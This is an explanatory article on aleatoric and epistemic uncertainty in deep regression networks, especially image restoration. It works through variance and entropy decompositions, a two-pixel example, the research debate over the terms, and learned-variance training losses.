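# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep regression, and how they are confused in image restoration

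## Two kinds of uncertainty in a regression network

A regression network is a neural network that predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house or the brightness of a pixel. Its predictions can be wrong for two reasons. The uncertainty is aleatoric when the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer, and epistemic when the input does but the network lacks the training or design to predict it. The difference matters in image restoration, the recovery of a clean picture from a noisy, blurred, shrunken or incomplete one, because a restored image can look convincing and still be wrong in its details.

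### What the network learns to output

The training data are pairs of an input x and its correct answer y, called the target. The network is a function f with many adjustable values, called weights. A loss function measures how far each prediction f(x) is from its target, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

This procedure does not require x to determine y. Suppose that three houses have identical listings and sell for 200, 210 and 400 thousand dollars. The network receives the same input for each house, so it must give the same output, which cannot match all three prices. It can instead learn about the conditional distribution p(y|x), the distribution of the target among all cases that share the input x.

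Which single number it ends up with depends on the loss. If the loss is the squared error, the expected loss for answering c is

$$E[(y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + (E[y \mid x] - c)^2 .$$

Only the second term depends on c, and it vanishes when c is the mean of p(y|x). For the three houses, that mean is 270 thousand. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that the mean minimizes the expected squared error for any shape of p(y|x), although people often associate squared error with bell-shaped noise. The first term is the part of the loss that remains even with a perfect network.

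For absolute error, |y − c|, the best answer is the median, here 210 thousand. Raising c a little increases the error for every target below c and reduces it by the same amount for every target above it, so the total is lowest when half the targets lie on each side. Both results are cases of a general rule set out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019): the best possible prediction at x is the value with the lowest expected loss under p(y|x). The mean of a distribution can be a value that never occurs; in this example, no house sold for 270 thousand.

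### Image restoration as regression

A restoration network is a regression network that outputs one number per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. The input x is the degraded image and the target y is the clean one, though imaging papers often swap the two letters. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) worked on a task of the same form, estimating the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Their loss is an average over the output pixels.

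Real training pairs are scarce because a camera seldom records the same scene both damaged and intact. Developers therefore usually make pairs by degrading a clean photograph in software, for example by adding random noise or shrinking it, and keeping the original as the target. For magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), they can discard some of the measurements from a complete scan, as if the scanner had stopped early. This gives them plenty of pairs with nearly exact targets, but the network trains only on the kinds of damage that somebody thought to simulate.

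Most image restoration problems are ill-posed, which here means that many clean images fit the same degraded image. The mathematical term also covers problems with no solution and problems whose solutions change abruptly when the data change slightly. Shrinking an image fourfold in each direction replaces every sixteen pixel values with one, which isn't enough to determine the original sixteen. When the degradation is noise, almost any clean image could have produced a given noisy image, though most would have required very improbable noise.

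Some candidates are far more plausible than others, and Bayes' rule says how much more:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y).$$

The factor p(x|y) describes the degradation, and p(y) describes how common each clean image is. Together they give the posterior p(y|x), the distribution of clean images that could have produced this degraded one. This is the same p(y|x) as in the house example, with an image in place of a price. A network trained with squared error therefore learns to approximate the average of these candidates. If the candidates are sharp but put an edge in slightly different places, their average has a soft edge, which is one reason such networks tend to give blurry results.

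### A coin and a Swahili word

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili can do no better than fifty-fifty when guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail, and the same is true of anyone guessing the result of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can remove it (the word means head), while the uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric because no book can.

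A probability alone is not enough to tell whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the probability of heads is 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nothing is known. For the unknown coin, 1/2 is the average over every bias from "always tails" to "always heads", all equally credible. Data distinguish the two cases, since after ten heads in a row the probability of another head is 11/12 for the unknown coin and still 1/2 for the fair one.

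In regression, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of correct answers that remains when the input is known. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) defines it as the variance Var(y|x) and counts everything else as epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true relation between input and output. For example, a network trained on thousands of suburban houses and two houseboats gives a poor estimate even of the average houseboat price, and data from five hundred more houseboat sales would mostly fix this. But if two houses with identical listings sell for 200 and 400 thousand, more sales of such houses would not narrow that gap, though they would show more exactly how wide it usually is.

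Hüllermeier and Waegeman identify two sources of epistemic uncertainty. The family of functions the developer chose may not contain the right one, or it may contain the right one but there may be too little training data to identify it. The next section covers how the total variance of a prediction divides into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and how far that division depends on the modeller's choices.

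### Noise that varies, and weights that might have been different

Aleatoric uncertainty can vary with the input. Statisticians call noise homoscedastic if its variance is the same for all inputs and heteroscedastic if the variance changes with the input. Kendall and Gal argue that the heteroscedastic case is the important one in computer vision. In their example, a model estimating distance from a single photograph should be confident about a richly textured scene with strong converging lines, but not about a blank wall. In image restoration, the lost pixels in a patch of clear sky were almost certainly the same blue as their neighbours, while those in a patch of grass could be filled in countless ways. Although statisticians call this spread noise, it comes from the information the degradation destroyed, not from any noise in the clean grass.

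Epistemic uncertainty is usually represented with a probability distribution over the network's weights, because many different settings of the weights fit a finite training set about equally well. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data, and combines it with the training pairs to get the posterior, which describes which weights are plausible given the data. Each setting of the weights gives a slightly different network. Epistemic uncertainty about an input is high when these networks disagree, and it would be zero if they all gave the same output. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners use approximations.

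Papers tend to call both the posterior over weights and the posterior over images "the posterior", so the two are easy to confuse. The posterior over weights is a distribution over networks given a training set, while the posterior over images is a distribution over possible original images given one degraded image. More training pairs narrow the posterior over weights but not the posterior over images, because they can't restore what shrinking or noise removed from that particular image. Imaging papers still disagree about whether the spread of the posterior over images should be called aleatoric or epistemic.

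The uncertainty a model reports can be wrong. It is calibrated when it matches the size or frequency of the model's actual errors. If a network attaches a 90% interval to each pixel, about 90% of the true values should fall inside. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish calibration averaged over all inputs from the much stricter requirement that it hold at each input. If three quarters of the pixels lie in smooth regions, where the intervals contain the truth 98% of the time, and the rest lie in fine texture, where they contain it 66% of the time, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The network then looks well calibrated but is badly overconfident in fine texture, where someone might want to look closely.

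Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from well-lit studio photographs and is then given photographs taken in dim rooms and with a scratched lens. The restoration equivalent is a network trained only on simulated noise that receives a real night-time photograph from a phone. The posterior over weights should help identify such inputs, since the training data did little to make the plausible networks agree on them. Kendall and Gal report that aleatoric uncertainty alone, which is what a learned noise variance estimates, does not identify them.

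### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, which TU Delft's engineering teaching page *Uncertainty Classification* defines as the rolling of dice. "Epistemic" comes from the Greek word for knowledge. Historians of probability used both terms before engineers did, to distinguish probability as a stable frequency from probability as a degree of belief.

Risk analysts needed the distinction because they had to put numbers on events that nobody could observe in advance. For the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico, analysts treated the disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years as aleatory (the engineers' spelling) and their own uncertainty about many of the model's inputs as epistemic, according to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*. Hora argued in a 1996 paper on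 hazardous waste that a clean separation is often impossible. Earthquake specialists built a method on keeping the two apart, and the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* predicted that handling uncertainty would take up much, if not most, of the work in any study that followed it.

A calculation by Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, shows why engineers care about the distinction. A structure has a strength with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and it carries a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. This probability reflects only aleatory uncertainty. Engineers have to estimate the four numbers from limited data, which adds epistemic uncertainty. If the mean strength is really 45, the same formula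 gives about 1 in 100. Li and colleagues complain that many analysts still mix the two sources when they compute such probabilities.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, defined the terms pragmatically. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. They also pointed out that epistemic uncertainty can make events that look independent dependent on each other. For example, if engineers have overrated a batch of steel, every beam from that batch is weaker than they think.

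Machine learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s. In *Reliable Classification* (2014), Senge, Bösner and colleagues proposed a binary classifier that reports the degree of each kind of uncertainty with each prediction, and they tested it on data about patients with chest pain. In 2017, Kendall and Gal applied the distinction to deep networks for vision, with methods that estimate both uncertainties for every pixel.

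According to Gruber and colleagues, "epistemic" uncertainty could originally come from missing knowledge of any kind relevant to the system's behaviour, including expert judgement, extra variables and the right class of model. Because deep networks are so flexible, researchers came to assume that they could represent the right function. Epistemic uncertainty then came to mean only uncertainty about the weights, which can be reduced with more training data. Most work on deep regression uses this narrower sense.

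### What the split is for

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that someone who has to act on a prediction immediately may not need to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The distinction becomes useful when they can choose what to do next. Senge and colleagues describe a doctor who realises that their doubt about a diagnosis comes from knowing too little about the disease, and who can therefore consult the literature or a colleague before deciding.

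High epistemic uncertainty in a regression network can be reduced with more training data similar to the uncertain inputs, or with a better model. Active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that people label next, relies on this. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and co-workers in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random examples or choosing them by overall uncertainty. Adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

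The remedy for high aleatoric uncertainty is a more informative measurement x, such as a longer exposure, a second photograph from another angle, or the scan lines that the MRI machine skipped. If no better measurement is available, the system can abstain and leave the case, or the uncertain region of the image, to a person. Mistaking either kind of uncertainty for the other wastes resources. A hospital that blames a lack of training data for uncertainty caused by missing scan data may collect thousands more examples and find the same region just as uncertain. If it makes the opposite mistake, it calls patients back for longer scans when the problem was too few knee scans in the training data.

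## How predictive variance divides, and what the division depends on

The predictive variance is the total variance a model assigns to the output for one input. If each network drawn from the posterior over weights outputs a mean and a variance, the law of total variance divides this total into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

### The law of total variance

Suppose someone picks a network W at random from the posterior over weights and then draws an output Y from the distribution that W predicts for the input x. This distribution has mean μ_W and variance σ_W². If m is the average of the means over all the plausible networks, the distance from m to Y has two parts:

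$$Y - m = (Y - \mu_W) + (\mu_W - m).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(Y − μ_W)(μ_W − m). The cross term averages to zero because the average of Y for any given network is μ_W. This leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{E_W[\sigma_W^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_W(\mu_W)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The aleatoric part is the average of the variances the networks predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of their predicted means. For example, suppose three equally plausible networks predict means of 2, 3 and 4 and variances of 1, 1 and 4. The aleatoric part is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The means average 3, so the epistemic part is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The predictive variance is the sum of the two parts, 8/3, of which three quarters is aleatoric.

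Kendall and Gal used this split for their vision networks. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) arrives at the same formula by giving a model two independent sources of randomness. One selects a hypothesis about how the data arise, and the other produces the variation within that hypothesis.

The formula is exact, but it describes the model's predictions, and both terms are only as accurate as the methods that estimate them. It also leaves out bias, an error that all the plausible networks share. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026), this bias makes the aleatoric estimate too high and the epistemic estimate too low.

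### Restoring two pixels from their average

The split is easy to work out in full for a very small restoration problem. Two pixels have brightnesses y₁ and y₂, measured from the average brightness. They are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A camera records only their average, a = (y₁ + y₂)/2, without noise. The task is to recover the two pixels from a.

If d is half the difference between the pixels, then y₁ = a + d and y₂ = a − d. The camera discards d, which has variance 0.5. For normally distributed pixels, a carries no information about d, so the best estimate of d is zero. The best estimate of each pixel is therefore a, with variance 0.5 around it. This variance is aleatoric because more training pairs would not reduce it, even though the problem contains no noise.

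If a = 1, the original pixels could have been (1, 1), (1.7, 0.3), (0.3, 1.7) or any other pair that averages 1. A perfectly trained network with a squared-error loss outputs (1, 1), which removes any edge between the two pixels. The errors are also linked, because if the first pixel is really 0.7 brighter than the estimate, the second must be 0.7 darker. A variance of 0.5 for each pixel doesn't capture this link, so drawing the two pixels independently from their separate distributions would produce pairs whose average doesn't match the camera's reading.

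The epistemic part comes from having to learn the best estimate. Suppose the developer doesn't know that the best estimate is a, and fits a line y₁ ≈ wa to N training pairs by least squares. The posterior over weights is then a distribution over the slope w, the only weight. The variance of a fitted slope is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared inputs. Here d acts as the noise, with variance 0.5, and a² averages 0.5, so the slope's variance is about 0.5/(0.5N) = 1/N. The prediction wa therefore has an epistemic variance of about a²/N.

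| Training pairs | Average a | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.5001 |

An average of 3 is more than four standard deviations from the centre of the training data, so it is an out-of-distribution input. The epistemic variance is nine times as high there as at a = 1, but it is still much smaller than the aleatoric variance. The predictive variance therefore rises only from 0.51 to 0.59, and someone who looked at it alone could easily miss that the input was unusual.

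The aleatoric variance is the same for every a only because the pixels are normally distributed. Suppose instead that each pixel is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, as in a scan of black-and-white text. The mean and variance of each pixel are unchanged, and the best estimate is still a. But an average of 1 or −1 now determines both pixels exactly, while an average of 0 means that one is black and one is white, in an unknown order, so each pixel has a variance of 1. Since an average of 0 occurs half the time, the aleatoric variance still averages 0.5, but it is now heteroscedastic.

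### Networks that agree on the mean and differ on the shape

The epistemic term in the law of total variance depends only on the networks' means, so it doesn't capture disagreement about how unpredictable the target is. One of the three networks above predicts four times as much variance as the others, but the split would be the same if all three had predicted a variance of 2.

Two networks can predict the same mean and variance but very different distributions, as Guilhoto and colleagues point out. In the two-pixel problem with a = 1, suppose one network predicts a normal distribution for the first pixel, with mean 1 and variance 0.5. A second network predicts an edge of fixed size but unknown direction between the pixels, so that the first pixel is either 0.29 or 1.71. This prediction also has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The epistemic variance is therefore zero, although the first network's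 most probable value is impossible under the second network's prediction.

This omission is harmless if the only aim is a restored image with low squared error, since both networks lead to the same best answer. It matters if the aim is to see plausible originals, or to choose the training examples that would show which network is right.

Entropy takes the whole shape of a distribution into account. For an output with density p(y), it is

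$$H(Y) = -\int p(y) \ln p(y)\, dy ,$$

and for an output with a few possible values, a sum over those values replaces the integral. The entropy is high when the outcome is hard to predict. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The total splits into two terms, much as the variance does:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{E_W[H(Y \mid W, x)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; W \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

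The first term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second, the mutual information between the output and the choice of network, is how much the output's entropy would fall, on average, if we knew which network was right. It is zero only if all the networks predict the same distribution. For the two networks that disagree about the edge, it is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two equally plausible networks, because seeing the true pixel would be enough to tell which one was right.

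The fair coin from the previous section has 0.69 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The unknown coin has the same total, split into 0.5 nats of aleatoric and 0.19 nats of epistemic uncertainty. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which, all 0.69 nats are epistemic.

For pixel values and other continuous quantities, the aleatoric entropy is harder to interpret because it depends on the units and can be negative. With 100 training pairs and a = 1, the two-pixel problem has an aleatoric entropy of 1.07 nats per pixel. Measuring brightness in units ten times as large changes this to −1.23 nats. The mutual information is about 0.01 nats whatever the brightness units.

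The mutual information measures how much the networks disagree relative to the noise. When the networks predict the same variance and their means are normally distributed, it equals ½ ln(1 + epistemic variance/aleatoric variance). In a smooth patch of sky, where neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, averaging two pixels leaves an aleatoric variance of 0.05. An epistemic variance of 0.01 then corresponds to 0.09 nats, about nine times as much as it would if the pixels were independent. Maps of epistemic variance and mutual information can therefore highlight different parts of the same image.

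Mutual information is also harder to compute. Combining several networks that each predict a normal distribution gives a mixture of normal distributions, whose entropy has no exact formula. Guilhoto and colleagues derived a lower bound that is quick to compute and used it to choose examples for active learning. On three benchmarks whose targets cluster around several separate values, this method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including random choice and choice by variance.

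### One formula for many measures

Variance and entropy belong to a larger family. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, derive both from the theory of forecasting. A scoring rule S(Q, y) is the penalty for forecasting the distribution Q when the outcome is y. Write S(Q, P) for the average penalty when outcomes come from the true distribution P. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower average penalty than P itself. The average penalty then divides into

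$$S(Q, P) = \underbrace{S(P, P)}_{\text{Bayes risk}} + \underbrace{S(Q, P) - S(P, P)}_{\text{excess risk}} .$$

The Bayes risk is the penalty that remains even for a perfect forecaster, so it is aleatoric. The excess risk is the additional penalty for not knowing P, and Fishkov and colleagues associate it with epistemic uncertainty. Under squared error, the Bayes risk in the house-price example is the variance of the prices, and the excess risk is the squared distance between the prediction and their mean. If the penalty is −ln Q(y), the Bayes risk is the entropy of P.

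P is unknown, so Fishkov and colleagues substitute the predictions of the plausible networks for it. Under squared error, the three networks with variances 1, 1 and 4 give a Bayes risk of 2, the same as before, and the third network contributes two thirds of it. Weather forecasters often use another rule, the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with the outcome. Its Bayes risk for a normal distribution is proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the third network contributes only half of the total. A single network that predicts a huge variance therefore distorts this measure less than it distorts the one based on squared error.

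The epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of forecast Q. If Q is the average of the three means, the excess risk under squared error is 2/3, as in the law of total variance. Fishkov and colleagues also consider drawing both the forecast and the "truth" at random from the networks. The average squared difference between two such means is 4/3, exactly twice as much. This factor of two doesn't change how inputs rank by epistemic uncertainty, but it does change how the epistemic number compares with the aleatoric one and what the two add up to.

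Fishkov and colleagues tested how the measures change when the networks' predictions change in known ways. They began with means spread evenly between −1 and 1 and variances spread evenly between 1 and 2, then raised the variances to between 2 and 3 while keeping the spread of the means the same. All the epistemic measures based on squared error stayed the same, while most of the others fell. They prefer no change to a fall, which favours squared error for anyone who wants to read the epistemic measure separately from the noise.

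Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show that the variance split and the entropy split are both versions of the law of total variance, each with a different measure of distance. For the entropy split, this holds when the output is one of a few classes but not when it is continuous, because the entropy of a continuous output can be negative and a variance can't. They conclude that many disputes about which measure is right are disputes about which loss to use. On this view, someone who judges restored images by squared error has a good reason to use the variance.

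### Changing the input or the model

All these formulas assume a fixed input and a fixed set of candidate networks. If the developer changes either, some aleatoric uncertainty can become epistemic, or the reverse.

Adding an input feature normally reduces aleatoric uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes of points that overlap when plotted along one feature and separate when plotted along two. Aleatoric uncertainty falls, but epistemic uncertainty rises because the same number of points is spread over a plane instead of a line, with more empty space between them.

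The two-pixel problem shows a similar trade-off. Suppose a second sensor reads the first pixel directly, with noise of variance 1.5. The aleatoric variance of that pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.375. However, the developer must now fit two coefficients instead of one, so with 100 training pairs the epistemic variance, averaged over typical inputs, rises from 0.005 to 0.0075. But if the second sensor is perfect, both variances fall to zero, because two training pairs are enough to find the coefficients exactly.

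A change of model can have the same effect. Suppose the developer of the two-pixel network ignores a and predicts the same brightness for every picture. The errors then have a variance of 1, and more training pairs don't reduce it, so it looks aleatoric. Replacing the constant with a line reduces the variance to 0.5. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that a richer model can learn structure that a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. Richer models also need more data. If the developer lets the line cross the axis anywhere instead of forcing it through zero, the epistemic variance at a = 1 with 100 pairs rises from 0.01 to about 0.015.

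Alamri and colleagues demonstrated this with neural networks on an artificial classification problem where they knew the true class probabilities at every input. They trained networks with between 1 and 64 units in each of two hidden layers. With 20,000 training examples, the networks with one or two units per layer were more uncertain than they should have been. More data would not have helped, so someone who identified aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains with more data would have called the excess aleatoric. It disappeared when they widened the networks. With only 200 examples, wide networks nearly memorised the data and became overconfident, and an intermediate width came closest to the true probabilities.

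For the two pixels, once the input is *a* and the population of pictures is fixed, the variance is 0.5, whether or not a model represents it correctly. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention that is not intrinsic to the data, which is therefore only partly true here. Adding a sensor changes the variance, while fitting a constant instead of a line only gives a wrong estimate of it. A developer with a large unexplained variance should therefore try a more flexible model before blaming the measurements.

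The word "irreducible" also has two meanings. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model from uncertainty built into the underlying physical theory. According to quantum mechanics, no measurement can predict when a radioactive atom will decay. The missing difference between two pixels is irreducible only in the first sense, because a sharper camera would have recorded it.

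### Data that never settle the question

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove, and measure it with mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. In Young's example, the input is 0 or 1, and every training point has input 0. The labels at 0 are fair coin flips. The label at 1 is always the same, but it depends on a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

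The predicted label at input 1 has 0.69 nats of uncertainty. All of it is mutual information with the hidden bit, so it is epistemic by the usual measure. But it is not epistemic by the usual definition if all further examples have input 0, because no number of them reduces it. A single example with input 1 removes it completely.

A less extreme version is likely to be common in practice. If each training example has a one in a thousand chance of having input 1, there is a 37% chance that none of the first thousand do. The uncertainty eventually vanishes with more examples, but the developer may not be able to afford enough of them.

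Young divides uncertainty into three categories. It is aleatoric if it would remain even for someone who knew the hidden bit, "sample-reducible" if more of the same data would remove it, and "mechanism-reducible" if removing it requires data from a different source. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is common in image restoration. If a network was trained only on simulated noise, another million simulated pairs would not prepare it for photographs from a real phone, but a few real pairs might.

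Defenders of the definition can reply that "more data" was always meant to include data from elsewhere. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but objects that people apply the definition as though it meant more of the same data, for example when they check an epistemic estimate by seeing whether it shrinks as the training set grows. Definitions that don't mention reducibility avoid the problem. Gruber and colleagues define the aleatoric part as the variance of y given x under the true relation. Under this definition, Young's example has no aleatoric uncertainty at input 1, and all the uncertainty there is epistemic, however hard it is to remove.

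### The dispute over the two terms

Some researchers think problems like these make the distinction itself unsound. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing discussions are incoherent because researchers use two words for more than two things, including how uncertain a model is, how much that would change with more data, how well the model performs, and how widely the data vary. As a result, they argue, people design and evaluate methods on "shaky foundations".

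One of their objections, as Alamri and colleagues summarise it, is that the formula for mutual information contains no reference to learning or to new data, so calling the result "reducible" is an interpretation that the formula doesn't justify. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty as the loss a model expects from its own best decision, then calculating how far that loss would be expected to fall after collecting specified further data. For the two pixels, with 100 training pairs, squared error and a = 1, the expected loss is 0.51, and unlimited further pairs would reduce it by 0.01. Both numbers are the same as before, but the 0.01 is now defined as the reduction from specified data, in this case unlimited further pairs.

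More data can increase predictive uncertainty. When Alamri and colleagues gave their overconfident networks more data, the predictions became more accurate and also more uncertain.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) reach a similar verdict in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, which reviews examples, measurements and theoretical arguments. They conclude that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other, and they propose a spectrum of uncertainties in place of two categories. The coins above show one such conflict. Wimmer and co-workers proposed in 2023 that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, as with the unknown coin. But mutual information is greatest for the coin known to have two heads or two tails, for which nearly every possibility has already been ruled out. Both ideas are reasonable, but the first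 concerns how many hypotheses remain, and the second how much their predictions for the next toss differ.

Researchers disagree mostly about what epistemic uncertainty means. According to *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), they largely agree on the meaning of aleatoric uncertainty when they define it through entropy, but many treat epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty remains, which leaves it open to competing interpretations.

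Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defended the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). According to Alamri and colleagues, they argue that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what a stated set-up allows to change, such as the amount of data, the input features or the family of models, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction. On this view, the critics have found flaws in particular mathematical formulations and wrongly blamed the distinction itself.

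The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Neither believes that an uncertainty is reducible or irreducible in itself, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already argued in 2009 that the terms depend on the modeller's options. The defence answers the charge of incoherence, because a distinction can depend on a set-up and still be clear once someone describes it. It is weaker against the complaint about practice, since authors often report an "aleatoric" map without saying what they held fixed. Alamri and colleagues take a middle position, that the terms are meaningful if authors state which resource could reduce the uncertainty, whether data, computing time or a larger model.

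For the two pixels, suppose that the camera records only their average, the model is a straight line through zero, and further data means more pairs from the same population. Then 0.5 of the variance is aleatoric and 0.01 is epistemic. A photographer who can retake the picture with a sharper lens is working under different assumptions and can remove both.

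## Estimating aleatoric uncertainty with a learned variance

In the two-pixel problem, the aleatoric variance of 0.5 followed from the known distribution of the pixels. Nobody knows the distribution of real photographs that well, so a restoration network has to learn the variance from examples. The usual method gives the network a second output for every pixel and trains both outputs with a single loss. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call this method the de facto standard and trace it to a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend.

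### A loss that needs no variance labels

For each input x, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². If the target follows a normal distribution with these parameters, the negative logarithm of its density is, apart from a constant,

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2 .$$

The loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is low when the predicted distribution gives the observed target high probability. In Kendall and Gal's version, the network outputs s = ln σ² instead of σ², and the loss becomes ½e⁻ˢ(y − μ)² + ½s, averaged over the pixels. Every value of s gives a positive variance, so the loss never divides by zero. Restoration papers still use this form. *Unifying Heterogeneous Degradations* (2026), which trains one model to repair many kinds of damage, uses it unchanged to obtain an uncertainty map.

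The training pairs contain no variances, but the squared errors supply the same information. Suppose μ is fixed, and average the loss over all targets that share the input x. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

$$\sigma^2 = E[(y-\mu)^2 \mid x] .$$

A variance below the optimum raises the first term of the loss more than it lowers the second, and a variance above the optimum raises the second term more than it lowers the first. If μ is also at its best value, the mean of p(y|x), then the learned σ² is Var(y|x). In the two-pixel problem with μ = a, the expected loss is 0.31 for a predicted variance of 0.25, 0.15 for the correct variance of 0.5, and 0.25 for a variance of 1.

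Although the loss is derived from the normal distribution, the targets don't have to follow one. Zheng, Dewil and Arias (2026), in *Self-Supervised Uncertainty Estimation For Super-Resolution of Satellite Images*, point out that the loss has its minimum at the true mean and variance whatever the shape of the posterior over images, and that the literature often overlooks this. For example, suppose two pixels are each either −1 or 1, and the network sees only their average. When the average is 0, the network learns a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each pixel, which is correct even though neither pixel is ever near 0. When the average is 1, the true variance is zero and the loss falls without limit as the predicted variance shrinks, so in practice the developer has to set a minimum variance.

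The logarithm is essential. *Revisiting ℓ1 Loss in Super-Resolution* (He and Cheng, 2022) examines a loss without it. The network also outputs μ and σ, but the loss is the absolute error of a random draw, |y − (μ + σz)|, where z is standard normal. Adding symmetric noise to a prediction can't reduce its expected absolute error, so the expected loss is lowest at σ = 0, and σ did drift towards zero in training. He and Cheng replaced the learned σ in this loss with the actual residual, |y − μ|.

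### The Laplace version

Many restoration networks train on absolute error, which corresponds to a Laplace distribution, a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal one. If b is its scale, the loss is

$$L = \frac{|y-\mu|}{b} + \ln b .$$

The best μ is now the median, and the best b is the targets' mean absolute distance from it. For the three houses with identical listings, b is 67 thousand dollars, while the Gaussian loss gives a standard deviation of 92 thousand.

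Some papers, such as *Uncertainty-Driven Loss for Single Image Super-Resolution* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2021), call b the variance. The variance of a Laplace distribution is 2b², and this conversion is correct only if the targets follow that distribution. The targets in the two-pixel problem are normally distributed, so a perfectly trained Laplace network outputs b = 0.56, which converts to a variance of 0.64 instead of the true variance of 0.5. Its uncertainty map would still rank the pixels sensibly in this problem, but adding its values to an epistemic variance would give the wrong total.

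### How poorly fitted regions stop being learned

Training adjusts the mean according to the derivative of the loss. For the Gaussian version this is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2},$$

the residual divided by the predicted variance. Under squared error it would be proportional to the residual alone. Kendall and Gal count the division as an advantage and call it learned attenuation. If some training labels are wrong, the network can predict a high variance for such inputs, which then have less influence on the weights.

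Dividing the residual by the predicted variance does harm when the residual is large only because the network hasn't learned the region yet. Suppose a network restores smooth areas with a typical error of 0.01 and textured areas with a typical error of 0.3, and its predicted variances match these errors, at 0.0001 and 0.09. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction is 30 times as large for a textured pixel as for a smooth one. Under the likelihood, the gradient is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for the smooth pixel and 0.3/0.09 = 3.3 for the textured one, so the smooth pixel's is 30 times as large. If the smooth areas improve further, their variance shrinks and the imbalance grows.

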